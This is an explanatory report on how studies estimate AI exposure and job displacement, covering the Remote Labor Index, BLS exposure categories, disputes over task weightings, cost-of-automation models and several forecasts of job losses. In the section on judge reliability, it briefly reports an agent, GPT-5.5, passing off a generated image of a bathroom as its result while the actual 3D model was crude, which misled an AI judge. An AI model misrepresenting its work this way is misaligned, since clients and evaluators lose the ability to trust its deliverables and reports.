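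Some of the early increase came from giving agents a better set-up. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents had at most $30 to spend per project at launch, and those that operated a desktop computer had an hour by default. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. But the models matter too. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same set-up in July as Fable 5, apart from a smaller budget, and passed on only 6.3 percent of projects.

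### Which creative projects succeed

Mazeika and colleagues describe which projects the agents of 2025 could do, but do not give a success rate for each type. Most of the successes were creative. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also produced acceptable logos and advertisements, including two Halloween promotions for a food business. Outside creative work, they did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts.

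Video was much harder. One agent delivered eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings, robotic voices, or a house that changed appearance between views. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of all deliverables and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7 percent.

By July 2026 the tree-care advertisement had smoother animation that followed the voice-over better. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work. Fable 5.2's overall rate is more than twice Fable 5's, so it may well do better on such a project, but an overall rate isn't enough to confirm that.

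In the July results, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes rather than the hours a person would need, yet they failed at things a skilled professional does quickly, like transcribing music or playtesting a game. Estimates of the hours that tasks take, such as those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, are therefore useful for weighting exposure, but not for predicting which hours AI will be able to take over.

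### How reliable the judges are

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time.

Their other checks are more convincing. They reviewed every success, which guards against generous marking. To check for harsh marking, two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. Because the sample was small, they could conclude only that the rate of such errors was probably below 5.8 percent. That margin was large compared with the 2025 score of 2.5 percent, but it matters little for a score of 41.3 percent.

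When the Center for AI Safety replaced the human judges with an AI, the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. Catching this meant opening the 3D file, which AI judges are bad at. However, the AI judge did rank the AI models in almost the right order. The language models that rate exposure or judge whether Copilot completed a task may also produce rankings that are more trustworthy than their percentages.

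### A finished project and a replaced worker

An automation rate of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can replace 41.3 percent of freelancers. The choice of projects distorts the comparison in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves a team, talking to a client or physical presence, which removed performing arts and photography and makes AI look more capable than it would across all creative work. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes AI look less capable.

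AI's measured performance can vary greatly with the kind of work tested. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent, while the best model on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, matched or beat professionals 74 percent of the time. The comparison comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by Epoch AI. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing and take people about seven hours on average, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia projects.

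Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on such tests would not show that AI can take over a whole profession. In the tests, every brief is complete, the files contain only what the agent needs, and the agent delivers once. An editor usually has to find out what the director wants, show a cut, and revise it when the director changes his mind. Brand and Burnham expect AI would shift such jobs towards planning, delegating and checking. The scores in their article are out of date, but their argument is about how the tests are designed and doesn't depend on the scores.

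Freelancers are more exposed than employees. A freelancer who makes logos or short advertisements sells the kind of self-contained project that the index contains, and she loses paid work each time a commission goes to an AI, even if AI can't do everything she does. The low cost of trying AI makes this more likely. The average attempt in 2025 cost $2.34, and even the $150 budget for Fable 5 was less than a quarter of the average project's price, so a client can afford to let an agent try first and hire a person only if it fails. But the client must be able to recognise a failure, and more than half of Fable 5.2's attempts fall short of the freelancer's work.

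An estimator also cannot apply the automation rate directly to a table of occupations. Mazeika and colleagues sorted their projects by Upwork's categories because O*NET's descriptions, written for long-term occupations, did not fit freelance projects well. An animated advertisement may combine the work of a writer, an animator, a sound technician and an editor, and a pass for the whole advertisement does not give a separate score for any of those occupations.

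### The government's four categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined the two usage measures with three older scores in its AI exposure categories. The five measures differ in what they use as evidence:

| Measure | Evidence | Date of AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Gig workers link AI applications to human abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | People and GPT-4 judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes | 2023 |
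| Eisfeldt and colleagues | GPT-3.5 applies the same framework | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Use of Copilot | Mostly 2024 |

The scores are on different scales, so the Bureau first converted each into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then took the median of the three potential-exposure ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. Suppose film editors ranked at 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 on potential exposure, and at 0.20 and 0.50 on usage (invented numbers). The medians would be 0.55 and 0.35. A clustering algorithm then sorted occupations with similar pairs of medians into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. For the 75 of 831 occupations that at least one measure didn't cover, the Bureau predicted the missing rank from the other measures and the broad occupational group.

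The five measures are not fully independent, because three of them rely on the same idea of what a language model can speed up. Eisfeldt and colleagues reused the framework of Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed. Using the median gives that idea more influence, because when the two scores based on it agree and Felten's differs, the median is always one of the two that agree.

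The main weakness for film and media is that most of the measures leave out image and video generation. The Bureau acknowledges this, and that the potential-exposure scores are based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. An animator's category therefore mostly reflects how much language models can help with the work, and reflects little of what a video generator could do. The categories are not forecasts, and the Bureau warns that even a "low" rating does not mean an occupation is safe from technological change.

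The Bureau of Labor Statistics took a broader view in the research for its employment projections, which considered image and video generation. It expects most AI-related changes to occur in a few areas, including arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. It does not say that all of these changes are job losses, and some were already part of earlier projections.

### How far the indices agree

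Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between Microsoft's score and the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. One measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other, far more than the 11 percent that Frank and colleagues found on average among older measures. This agreement is stronger evidence than most because one measure comes from judgements about tasks and the other from what people did with a chatbot. Anthropic's figures also fit the 2023 ratings, with only 3 percent of Claude use going to tasks that the ratings counted as unexposed. But that share partly reflects which tasks people choose to bring to a chatbot, and it doesn't show that they use AI for most of the tasks with high ratings.

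The correlation of 0.73 also weights each occupation by employment, so the millions of shop assistants and office clerks largely determine it. The two measures could disagree completely about film editing and the figure would barely change.

The measures differ on whether AI exposure is concentrated in well-paid work. Earlier studies found that exposure rises strongly with wages, but Microsoft's score has a correlation of only 0.13 with wages. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect the difference is partly because earlier studies did not weight occupations by employment. On Microsoft's measure, then, the share of wages exposed would be closer to the share of work exposed than those studies imply.

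The disagreement need not matter for every question. EIG (2025), a study by the US research organisation Economic Innovation Group, compared employment outcomes for more and less exposed workers and got similar findings with five exposure measures. A comparison of large groups can still be accurate when many individual occupations are scored wrongly.

An estimate for a single creative occupation doesn't have that protection. The sources agree about writers, who score near the top on both Eloundou and colleagues' measure and Microsoft's, and the Remote Labor Index left out content writing because AI was already good at it. Proofreaders rank higher on Microsoft's measure than the 2023 ratings implied. Microsoft gives the group that includes graphic designers a middling score, yet logos and advertisements were among the first paid projects that agents completed to a professional standard. The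 group that includes sound technicians scores just 0.18, although agents could already do several kinds of audio editing in 2025. An index based on use of a text chatbot probably understates what AI can do in these two occupations.

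## Turning task scores into a share of the workforce

Researchers who agree on every task's score can still publish national figures that differ by a factor of two. They have to decide how much a partly exposed task counts, how exposed a job must be before they include it, and whether to add up workers, occupations or wages. Each of these decisions can move the result by many percentage points, even though none concerns what AI can do.

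### Twenty percent or forty

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) estimates that 20 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) is exposed to AI. Arnon's September 2025 study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates 40 percent. Both start from the same T0 to T4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much of each task AI could complete. Both then combine the task ratings by occupation, weight the occupations by total wages, and treat the exposed share of wages as the exposed share of GDP.

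Most of the gap comes from the dispute over T2. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read T2's score of 0.5 as exactly half and therefore set it to zero. Arnon scored T2 and T3 at the midpoints of their ranges, which put T2 at 0.7 and raised T3 from 0.75 to 0.95. In an expanded version, he also counted T1 tasks, at 0.25.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks: three at T0, two at T1, three at T2, one at T3 and one at T4. The table gives each set of weights, the score this occupation would get under it, and the national result Arnon reports for it.

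| Level | Share of the task AI could do | Tasks in the example | Eloundou and colleagues | Acemoglu | Arnon, baseline | Arnon, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | Up to 50 percent | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| T2 | 50 to 90 percent | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T3 | 90 to 99 percent | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| T4 | All of it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
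| **Score of the occupation** | | | 37.5% | 17.5% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| **National share** | | | 38% | 20% | 40% | 48% |

Acemoglu's score is (0.75 + 1) ÷ 10, or 17.5%, because only two of the ten tasks count. Arnon's baseline is (3 × 0.7 + 0.95 + 1) ÷ 10, or 40.5%. The T2 tasks account for 21 points of the 23-point gap, and Arnon's higher weight for T3 accounts for the other two. T3 probably matters more nationally, since Arnon places over a quarter of US employment in that band. An extra 0.2 on a quarter of all work would account for about five of the twenty points nationally.

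Arnon's reading of T2 fits the original definition better. Acemoglu's 20 percent is still usable, but it measures something narrower, roughly the share of work made up of tasks that AI could do at least 90 percent of. Arnon's 0.7 is also a guess, because nobody knows where in the range of 50 to 90 percent most T2 tasks fall, and he notes that the exact bounds of the categories are unclear. The invented occupation scores 34.5 percent if its T2 tasks cluster near the bottom of that range and 46.5 percent if they cluster near the top.

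Eloundou's weights produce nearly the same national share as Arnon's baseline, but this doesn't necessarily mean that one confirms the other. In the example, the two are close because their differences offset each other. Counting T1 adds five points to Arnon's 40.5, and the lower weights for T2 and T3 subtract eight.

The dispute over T2 is about how to read ratings that may themselves be wrong. Eloundou and colleagues called their analysis of automation exploratory and did not check GPT-4's answers against human ones. They say so on a page of their *Science* paper that MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2024) reproduce in the lecture slides *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*

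Weighting the ten tasks by hours would also change these scores. If the worker spends half her time on the three T0 tasks and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, her score falls from 40.5 percent to about 29 percent with Arnon's weights, and from 17.5 percent to 12.5 percent with Acemoglu's. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings seems to have less effect. When Eloundou and colleagues tried it, their findings did not change significantly.

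### Where exposure begins

A cut-off can apply to tasks, to jobs or to both. Acemoglu and Arnon apply theirs to tasks, so a small improvement in AI near the middle of the scale can sharply raise a job's score. Suppose AI could do 45 percent of every task in a job. All the tasks are T1, and the job scores zero on Arnon's baseline. If a better model raises the 45 percent to 55, all the tasks become T2 and the job scores 70 percent, which makes it one of the most exposed in the country.

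The invented ten-task job scores only three points higher on Arnon's weights than on Eloundou's, but with a cut-off of 40 percent for jobs, everyone in it counts as exposed on Arnon's weights and nobody does on Eloundou's. Wording can also change the count. Writers often use "at least half" and "more than half" interchangeably, but exactly five of the job's ten tasks are at T2 or above, so it belongs in a count of jobs with at least half their tasks exposed and not in a count of those with more than half.

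One study can support both alarming and reassuring headlines, depending on the cut-off. With software counted at half weight, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. From the same scores, they estimate that only 18.5 percent are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed.

Arnon's results show an even wider spread. He counts 42 percent of US jobs as at least half exposed, but only around 1 percent as wholly exposed, meaning AI could do all the work without significant human oversight. Although he calls this exposure to automation, he includes AI that makes workers more efficient as well as AI that replaces them, so the 42 percent includes jobs in which AI would only assist workers.

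These figures are also probably not shares of whole jobs. Arnon finds no potential for AI in 29 percent of jobs. Eloundou and colleagues find that AI with added software could do at least some part of more than 71 percent of *tasks*, which leaves almost the same 29 percent. Few occupations consist entirely of tasks that AI can't help with, so the number makes more sense as a share of tasks. If so, the 42 percent is the share of work made up of tasks that AI could at least half do. The share of workers whose jobs are mostly exposed could be quite different.

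### Credit for software that may not exist

Eloundou and colleagues estimate in *Science* that the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected ranges from about 1.8 percent to just over 46 percent, depending only on how much added software they assume. Both figures use the same cut-off and task ratings.

The page that Autor and Thompson reproduce gives these figures as shares of occupations rather than jobs, at 1.8 and 46.2 percent, with 17.8 percent when software counts half. A share of occupations counts film editors as much as an occupation with millions of workers. The distinction makes little difference for these ratings. In the 2023 version, 47.3 percent of occupations and 49 percent of workers were above the cut-off with software counted in full. It could matter more with other ratings, or in a single industry where two or three occupations account for most of the jobs.

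Coincidentally, human raters also judged 46 percent of the tasks in an average occupation to be exposed when software counted in full. So "46 percent" can correctly describe either the share of tasks exposed or the share of occupations with at least half their tasks exposed, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how much the credit for software matters when the unit is workers. They took GPT-4's original ratings and counted US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5, while varying the weight of tasks that need added software or image capabilities. They then did the same with new ratings of their own. For these, seven openly available AI models judged each task using recent news and research, a description of working conditions, and instructions to work out which step takes the most time. The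 results are in millions of workers:

| Credit for added software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Three-quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

On the 2023 ratings, the exposed share of the workforce ranges from about 4 percent to 57 percent depending on the cut-off, even with the same task labels. Most of that change occurs between cut-offs of a quarter and three-quarters, so the estimate is sensitive around the usual choice of a half. At that cut-off, 27.7 percent of workers count as exposed, compared with 18.5 percent in the *Science* paper. Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings, which are higher on average than the human ones, and this probably explains much of the difference.

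The new ratings are less sensitive to the assumption because they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks, depending on the model, in the classes that need added software or image capabilities, compared with 41 percent in 2023. The share may be smaller partly because the new rubric describes an AI that can already browse the web and work in office programs. The new ratings show more exposure than the old ones when tasks in these classes get up to half credit, and less when they get three-quarters or more.

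Mouchel and colleagues' argument that no data can settle how much credit to give applies only to software nobody has built. Someone estimating the exposure of film editors could check whether a suitable tool is on sale today for each of the 22 tasks and keep the half weight for those where none exists.

The same study shows how a cut-off magnifies differences in the scores. Mouchel and colleagues also made a version of their index that adjusts the weight of each AI model to fit records of how people use Claude. Average exposure among the lowest-paid fifth of workers is about half as high in this version as on the 2023 ratings, but the share of those workers above the cut-off falls much further, from 4.7 percent to 0.5 percent. An agency that used the adjusted version to offer retraining only to workers above the cut-off would leave out nearly all of the low-paid workers it would have reached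 using the 2023 ratings.

### Wages reported as workers

In November 2025 *Fortune* reported in a headline that AI "can already replace nearly 12%" of the US workforce (Smith, *MIT report*, 2025). The number came from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a project of researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere. Their figure of 11.7 percent is a share of wage value, about $1.2 trillion a year, not a share of workers.

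The index starts from the skills that each of 923 occupations requires. Chopra and colleagues catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and used language models to infer which skills each tool can perform, then reviewed the results by hand. They weight each occupation's skills by how important and common they are and how far AI can automate them, which gives the occupation a score between 0 and 100 percent. They then combine these scores with employment and wages to get a total for a state or the country.

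An 11.7 percent share of wage value could mean that AI can do all the work of a small group of people, or about an eighth of everyone's work. In the second case, AI could not fully replace any single worker, although an employer with many staff in the same role might manage with fewer. The paper does not estimate how many workers AI could replace, although the headline implies nearly 18 million of the 151 million in the model. Chopra and colleagues write that the index measures technical exposure and does not predict job losses, the timing of adoption or net effects on employment. For example, they say financial analysts will not disappear even if AI can do much of their document processing.

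Smith's article does include this caveat, several paragraphs down. It also reports that the study focuses on jobs where AI can do the same tasks at a competitive or lower cost. That would make the figure much closer to a forecast of replacement, but the paper's description of the index includes no comparison of AI and labour costs. The index counts a skill as automatable if a language model can perform it using existing tools.

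The percentage depends on the unit being counted, even within the same paper. Chopra and colleagues report that current AI can technically perform about 16 percent of classified labour tasks, which is a third higher than the figure journalists used.

They also report a "Surface Index" of 2.2 percent, which covers only computing and technology occupations. They describe it as visible AI adoption, but like the 11.7 percent figure, it measures what AI could do, in the occupations where people already use it most. To test it, they sorted the states into three groups by the index and again by use of Claude. 69 percent of states landed in the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. This reasonably supports using the Surface Index to show where people use AI. It doesn't test the 11.7 percent figure, most of which comes from administrative, financial and professional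 work outside technology.

It is hard to tell whether the 11.7 percent is too high or too low. Chopra and colleagues assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation transfers to others, and say that this makes the index an upper bound. If a tool can summarise insurance claims, the same skill might count as automatable for an editor going through interview transcripts. Elsewhere they call their estimates conservative, because they count only tools already in production and leave out whatever the newest models could do. They also exclude robots. The paper doesn't establish whether the transfer assumption raises the figure more than these exclusions lower it.

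### What an estimate should disclose

Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an exposure index for use in policy should state the choices behind it and report the results under the alternatives. For a national percentage, a reader needs to know at least:

- how much each task counts within an occupation, and how much a partly exposed task counts
- the cut-off, and whether it applies to tasks or to whole jobs
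- what software the estimator assumes, and whether it exists yet
- whether the total adds up occupations, workers or wages, and whether it includes the self-employed
- the years of the AI ratings, the task lists, and the employment or wage data

A recent publication can contain old judgements, so their dates are easy to overlook. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how policy studies keep using the 2023 ratings, while newer measures are used mostly by researchers. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls for researchers to recheck such scores periodically.

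Arnon's 40 percent is a typical case. He published it in 2025 as a share of "current GDP", using wage data from 2021 to 2024, but the judgements about AI date from 2023. Acemoglu used the same judgements with wages from 2019 to 2022, so a small part of the gap between their results may come from changes in the workforce. The wages are easy to update because the government publishes new figures every year, but new wage figures don't make the judgements about AI any more current.

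## From exposure to lost jobs

A film editor whose tasks are exposed to AI loses her job only if AI can do them for less than she costs, her employer adopts it, and too few tasks remain to keep her on. Even then, the company might still need her if cheaper films sell well enough or if new tasks appear that only a person can do. Published estimates of displacement differ mainly in how they treat these conditions, and most leave out at least one.

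### Whether automating a task pays

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated which tasks US firms could profitably automate with computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises things in images. They chose computer vision because researchers can model its costs better than those of other AI.

Svanberg and colleagues open with the example of a small bakery. Checking the quality of food takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work, so a bakery that pays five bakers $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year by using a camera for the checks. A system that can tell good ingredients from spoiled ones costs far more than that. But most of its cost stays the same however much checking the system does, so automation starts to save money above a certain size, which they call the minimum viable scale.

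To find out which firms are large enough, they went through O*NET and picked out 414 vision tasks that exist in US businesses outside farming. For each task, they compared the cost of a system over five years with the cost of the people who do the work now:

cost of the people = pay and benefits per worker × share of the job the task takes up × number of workers who do it

The system costs $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain, plus the data and computing it needs to match a competent worker. The researchers surveyed people who knew the tasks to find out how accurate a competent worker has to be. By these figures, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to recover the engineering costs alone.

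Vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of all pay in these businesses, but those worth automating account for only 0.4 percent, or 23 percent of the pay for exposed tasks (calculated from unrounded figures). About 36 percent of jobs include at least one exposed vision task, but only 8 percent include one worth automating.

The number of firms that share a system matters more than what it costs to build. When Svanberg and colleagues made their cost assumptions more favourable one at a time, the share of work worth automating rose from 23 percent to at most 33 percent. Even with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it reached 49 percent, because the work is spread over many small firms. If a single system did each task for the entire economy, 88 percent would be worth automating.

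Some of the study's inputs are rough. It uses the same engineering cost for every task, taken from a single project that predicted time series rather than recognising images. About 40 percent of the tasks need accuracy above 95 percent, where the researchers had no cost data and had to extrapolate. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the study and one co-author works for IBM, which sells AI to businesses, though the finding that most automation doesn't pay is unlikely to help those sales.

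### Borrowing the 23 percent for generative AI

Arnon multiplies his 40 percent of exposed GDP by the ratio from computer vision to estimate how much of it firms will eventually automate:

40 percent × 0.23 = 9.2 percent of GDP

He expects this share to grow to around 15 percent over two decades, as exposed industries expand and more automation becomes profitable.

Using the ratio this way is a guess, because the 23 percent applies to firms that each build their own system. An editor who wants an interview transcribed can buy a subscription from a company that spreads the development cost over all its customers. Her case is closer to the one where 88 percent is cost-effective to automate.

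Svanberg and colleagues think the same economics will broadly apply to language models, which often still need extra training on a firm's specialised knowledge. But they note that skill with language carries over to new settings better than skill with images, and that firms already own plenty of text to train on. They leave open how many language tasks need no extra training. Their cost estimates are also for systems that recognise images, while much creative work consists of making them.

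*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, models firms that can choose to automate only part of a task. Because the last few points of accuracy cost the most to achieve, a firm may do best to give AI the easy cases and keep people for the rest. Automation is worth its cost for work that accounts for 10.8 percent of exposed pay if each firm builds its own system, and 96.7 percent if all the firms in an industry group share one. In the first case, most of the automation is partial. Arnon's 9.2 percent of GDP would become about 4 percent with the lower ratio and 39 percent with the higher one.

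Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, but their results support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would be cheapest for 95.8 percent of the exposed pay. Creative software that many studios rent is closer to that shared system, so the high cost of near-perfect accuracy may not protect an editor's job.

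### How quickly firms adopt it

Even profitable automation takes time to spread. Arnon finds that 40 to 50 percent of workers typically use a major new technology, such as the PC, ten years after its launch, and that adoption then slows. Generative AI started somewhat faster, with 26.4 percent of workers using it at work in the second half of 2024. But a film editor who polishes her e-mails with a chatbot counts as a user even if her employer hasn't changed how it makes films. According to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), only 9.3 percent of US companies in a recent survey had used generative AI in production during the previous two weeks.

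The speed of adoption also affects how much harm displacement does. Svanberg and colleagues report that private US employers eliminated about 11 percent of their jobs each year from 2017 to 2019, and created somewhat more. If AI displaced 6.5 percent of workers evenly over ten years, that would be 0.65 percent a year, and employers could make much of that cut by not replacing people who leave. Over two years, the same total would be more than 3 percent a year and would probably mean large layoffs.

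Nobody can forecast with much confidence how fast automation will spread. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulations, computer vision becomes cost-effective for half of the exposed work by 2026 if system costs halve every year. If costs fall by 10 percent a year, it is still cost-effective for less than half in 2042. In a Brookings article, some of the same researchers expect a burst of automation where it is already cost-effective, then a slower phase that depends on much cheaper AI or new ways of selling it.

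### What still needs a person

OpenAI's jobs framework lists three reasons why some work needs a person even when AI could do it well and cheaply. The law may require a licensed or accountable person, as it does in most US jurisdictions for court reporters, who must certify each transcript. The service may depend on a human relationship, as in teaching, or it may require physical work. OpenAI used its model GPT-5.4 to classify occupations by whether they need a person for any of these reasons.

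SHRM surveyed workers instead, and in the 2026 edition it estimates that 60.4 percent of US jobs have at least one nontechnical barrier to displacement. The most common barrier is that clients prefer a person, which applies to 62.7 percent of the jobs with a barrier. The others are legal requirements, company policies and the lower cost of using a person. Anyone who has already multiplied by a ratio like the 23 percent would count cost twice by also applying SHRM's cost barrier.

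Some barriers last longer than others. Laws are slow to change, but the share of protected jobs in which workers cite client preferences has fallen from 73.6 percent a year earlier. SHRM suggests that clients may be getting used to AI.

A barrier may also preserve an occupation but not every job in it. If a lawyer must sign every contract but AI drafts them, a firm may need fewer lawyers. The opposite can also happen, because the remaining tasks may become more valuable. An editor who gets a rough cut in an hour instead of a week could spend the rest of the week improving scenes with the director. OpenAI acknowledges that its framework simplifies how tasks fit together and may therefore overstate the risk of replacement.

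### Whether cheaper work sells

The effect of demand on employment depends on three numbers. Let *g* be the percentage by which labour productivity rises, *s* labour's share of the product's cost, and *e* the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. For small changes:

1. Each unit of the product takes about *g* percent less labour.
2. Labour is only part of the cost, so the cost of a unit falls by about *s* × *g* percent.
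3. If the company passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by the same percentage and they buy *e* × *s* × *g* percent more.
4. The company needs *e* × *s* × *g* percent more labour for the extra sales, but *g* percent less because each unit takes less work.

Adding the two effects gives:

percentage change in employment ≈ (*e* × *s* − 1) × *g*

If AI raises productivity by 20 percent, labour's share of cost (*s*) is 0.6 and the price elasticity of demand (*e*) is 0.5, employment falls by about 14 percent, since (0.5 × 0.6 − 1) × 20 = −14. If *e* is 2, employment rises by about 4 percent. Employment stays the same when *e* equals 1 ÷ *s*, or about 1.67. The approximation is slightly off for a gain as large as 20 percent, and an exact calculation with a constant elasticity gives a fall of 12 percent and a rise of 3 percent.

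The formula assumes that wages stay the same, that the AI costs nothing and that the company passes the full saving on to customers. If the company passes on only half of the saving, the 4 percent rise becomes an 8 percent fall.

For a single occupation, *s* is that occupation's share of the cost of whatever the customer buys. Suppose editing makes up 3 percent of the cost of a film, and only the editors become 20 percent more productive. The film gets 0.6 percent cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 2, the company sells only 1.2 percent more films and needs about 19 percent fewer editors. When a freelancer sells editing on its own, her labour is nearly the whole cost, so the same elasticity and productivity gain would raise demand for her labour by about 20 percent. Both results assume a fixed amount of editing per film, so editors would lose less if directors responded to cheaper editing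 by asking for more of it.

OpenAI is unusual in estimating an elasticity for every occupation, but its estimates are a model's answers. It asked a version of GPT-5.4 how much more of an occupation's output customers would want over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Graphic designers were among the most elastic occupations, and editors were in the middle, alongside physical therapists. These are presumably editors of text, since O*NET lists film editors separately. OpenAI's chart of the estimates ends at 1.8, so very few occupations would grow if labour were only 60 percent of the cost.

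OpenAI describes the elasticities as rough but largely consistent with published research. In one of its own comparisons, however, the model's estimate for teachers was between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study in Wisconsin found 0.72.

### Whether new tasks appear

Goldman Sachs says about 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and infers that technology created more than 85 percent of the jobs added since. That is good evidence that new work appears, but it doesn't show who gets it or how soon. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) mentions a million workers in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, and 216,000 construction jobs connected with data centres added since 2022. An analyst at the bank concedes that displaced knowledge workers may not suit the jobs most in demand well.

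New jobs in other occupations shorten unemployment, but a video editor who takes one has still been displaced from her old job. New tasks within video editing, such as checking generated footage for errors, can prevent that displacement.

### Four published conversions

Goldman Sachs, OpenAI and SHRM have all gone beyond exposure and estimated which jobs are at risk. So have researchers at Tufts University, in Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, published in 2026. They treat the steps very differently:

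| Estimate | Starting point | Cost and adoption | Need for a person | Extra demand | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | AI could automate 25 percent of work hours | Assumes wide adoption over ten years | Considers the cost of errors and links between tasks | Creates jobs after displacement | Create jobs after displacement |
| OpenAI | Exposure ratings from 2023 | No forecast | An AI model's judgement | An AI model's estimate | Left out |
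| Digital Planet | Records of Claude and Copilot use | Assumed growth curve | Lower losses for physical jobs | Only as reflected in past employment | Left out |
| SHRM | Workers' reports of automated tasks | Counts existing automation only | Workers' reports of barriers | Left out | Left out |

In 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that 2.5 percent of US jobs would be at risk if current uses of AI spread across the economy and employers cut staff in proportion to the time saved. Its baseline estimate, which assumes wide adoption of AI, was 6 to 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. The bank examined more than 800 occupations for how repetitive their tasks are, how much harm errors do, how closely tasks depend on one another, and how the value of the exposed tasks compares with wages. In the baseline, about one worker is displaced for every four jobs' worth of hours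 that AI could automate.

In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate to over 9 percent, or about 15 million workers over ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the research, gave the same figure on the bank's podcast, as quoted in GPA's *Goldman Sachs forecasts AI could displace 15 million workers* (2026). The new method tracks workers leaving existing jobs, so at least part of the increase may come from the change in method rather than from better AI.

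Goldman Sachs does not expect 15 million people to stay unemployed. In the past, each extra percentage point of productivity growth from technology raised unemployment by about 0.3 points, and the effect disappeared within two years. The bank expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent. Over ten years that is about 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by 0.45 points, close to the half-point rise the bank forecast in 2025. The forecast therefore relies on AI displacing people no faster, relative to productivity, than earlier technologies did. Goldman Sachs also has a business interest in the subject. It offers clients advice on investing in AI on the same page where its chief economist predicts that unemployment in ten years will be close to today's 4.1 percent.

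OpenAI sorts jobs into four groups instead of giving a displacement rate. It puts 18 percent of jobs at relatively higher short-term risk because they are highly exposed to AI, have little need for a person, and would see too little extra demand to offset this. Another 24 percent will be reorganised, 12 percent could grow, and 46 percent should change less in the short term. OpenAI says these figures are not forecasts of job losses. Employment may also fall in the reorganised group, where employers still need people but perhaps fewer of them, so the 18 percent is not an upper limit on losses.

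As a check, OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group as in the group with less change. But high-risk jobs also have over three times as much exposed work, and use as a share of that work is 26 percent in the high-risk group and 23 percent in the other. The comparison therefore gives little support to the framework's new parts, the judgements about human necessity and demand. OpenAI used its own model to make both judgements, and it sells the technology and benefits if the public expects a manageable transition.

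Digital Planet estimates that 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs, or about 6 percent, are at risk over the next two to five years. Records of chatbot use don't show how much of the work AI has taken over, so the researchers assumed that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25 percent automated and scaled the others to match. They then moved every task five steps along an S-shaped growth curve, so that a task now 1 percent automated would become 60 percent automated, and one at 10 percent would reach 94 percent.

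Digital Planet says in its methods paper that these steps do not correspond to any fixed number of years, so the "two to five years" does not come from the calculation. With four steps instead of five, the task that starts at 1 percent would reach only 36 percent.

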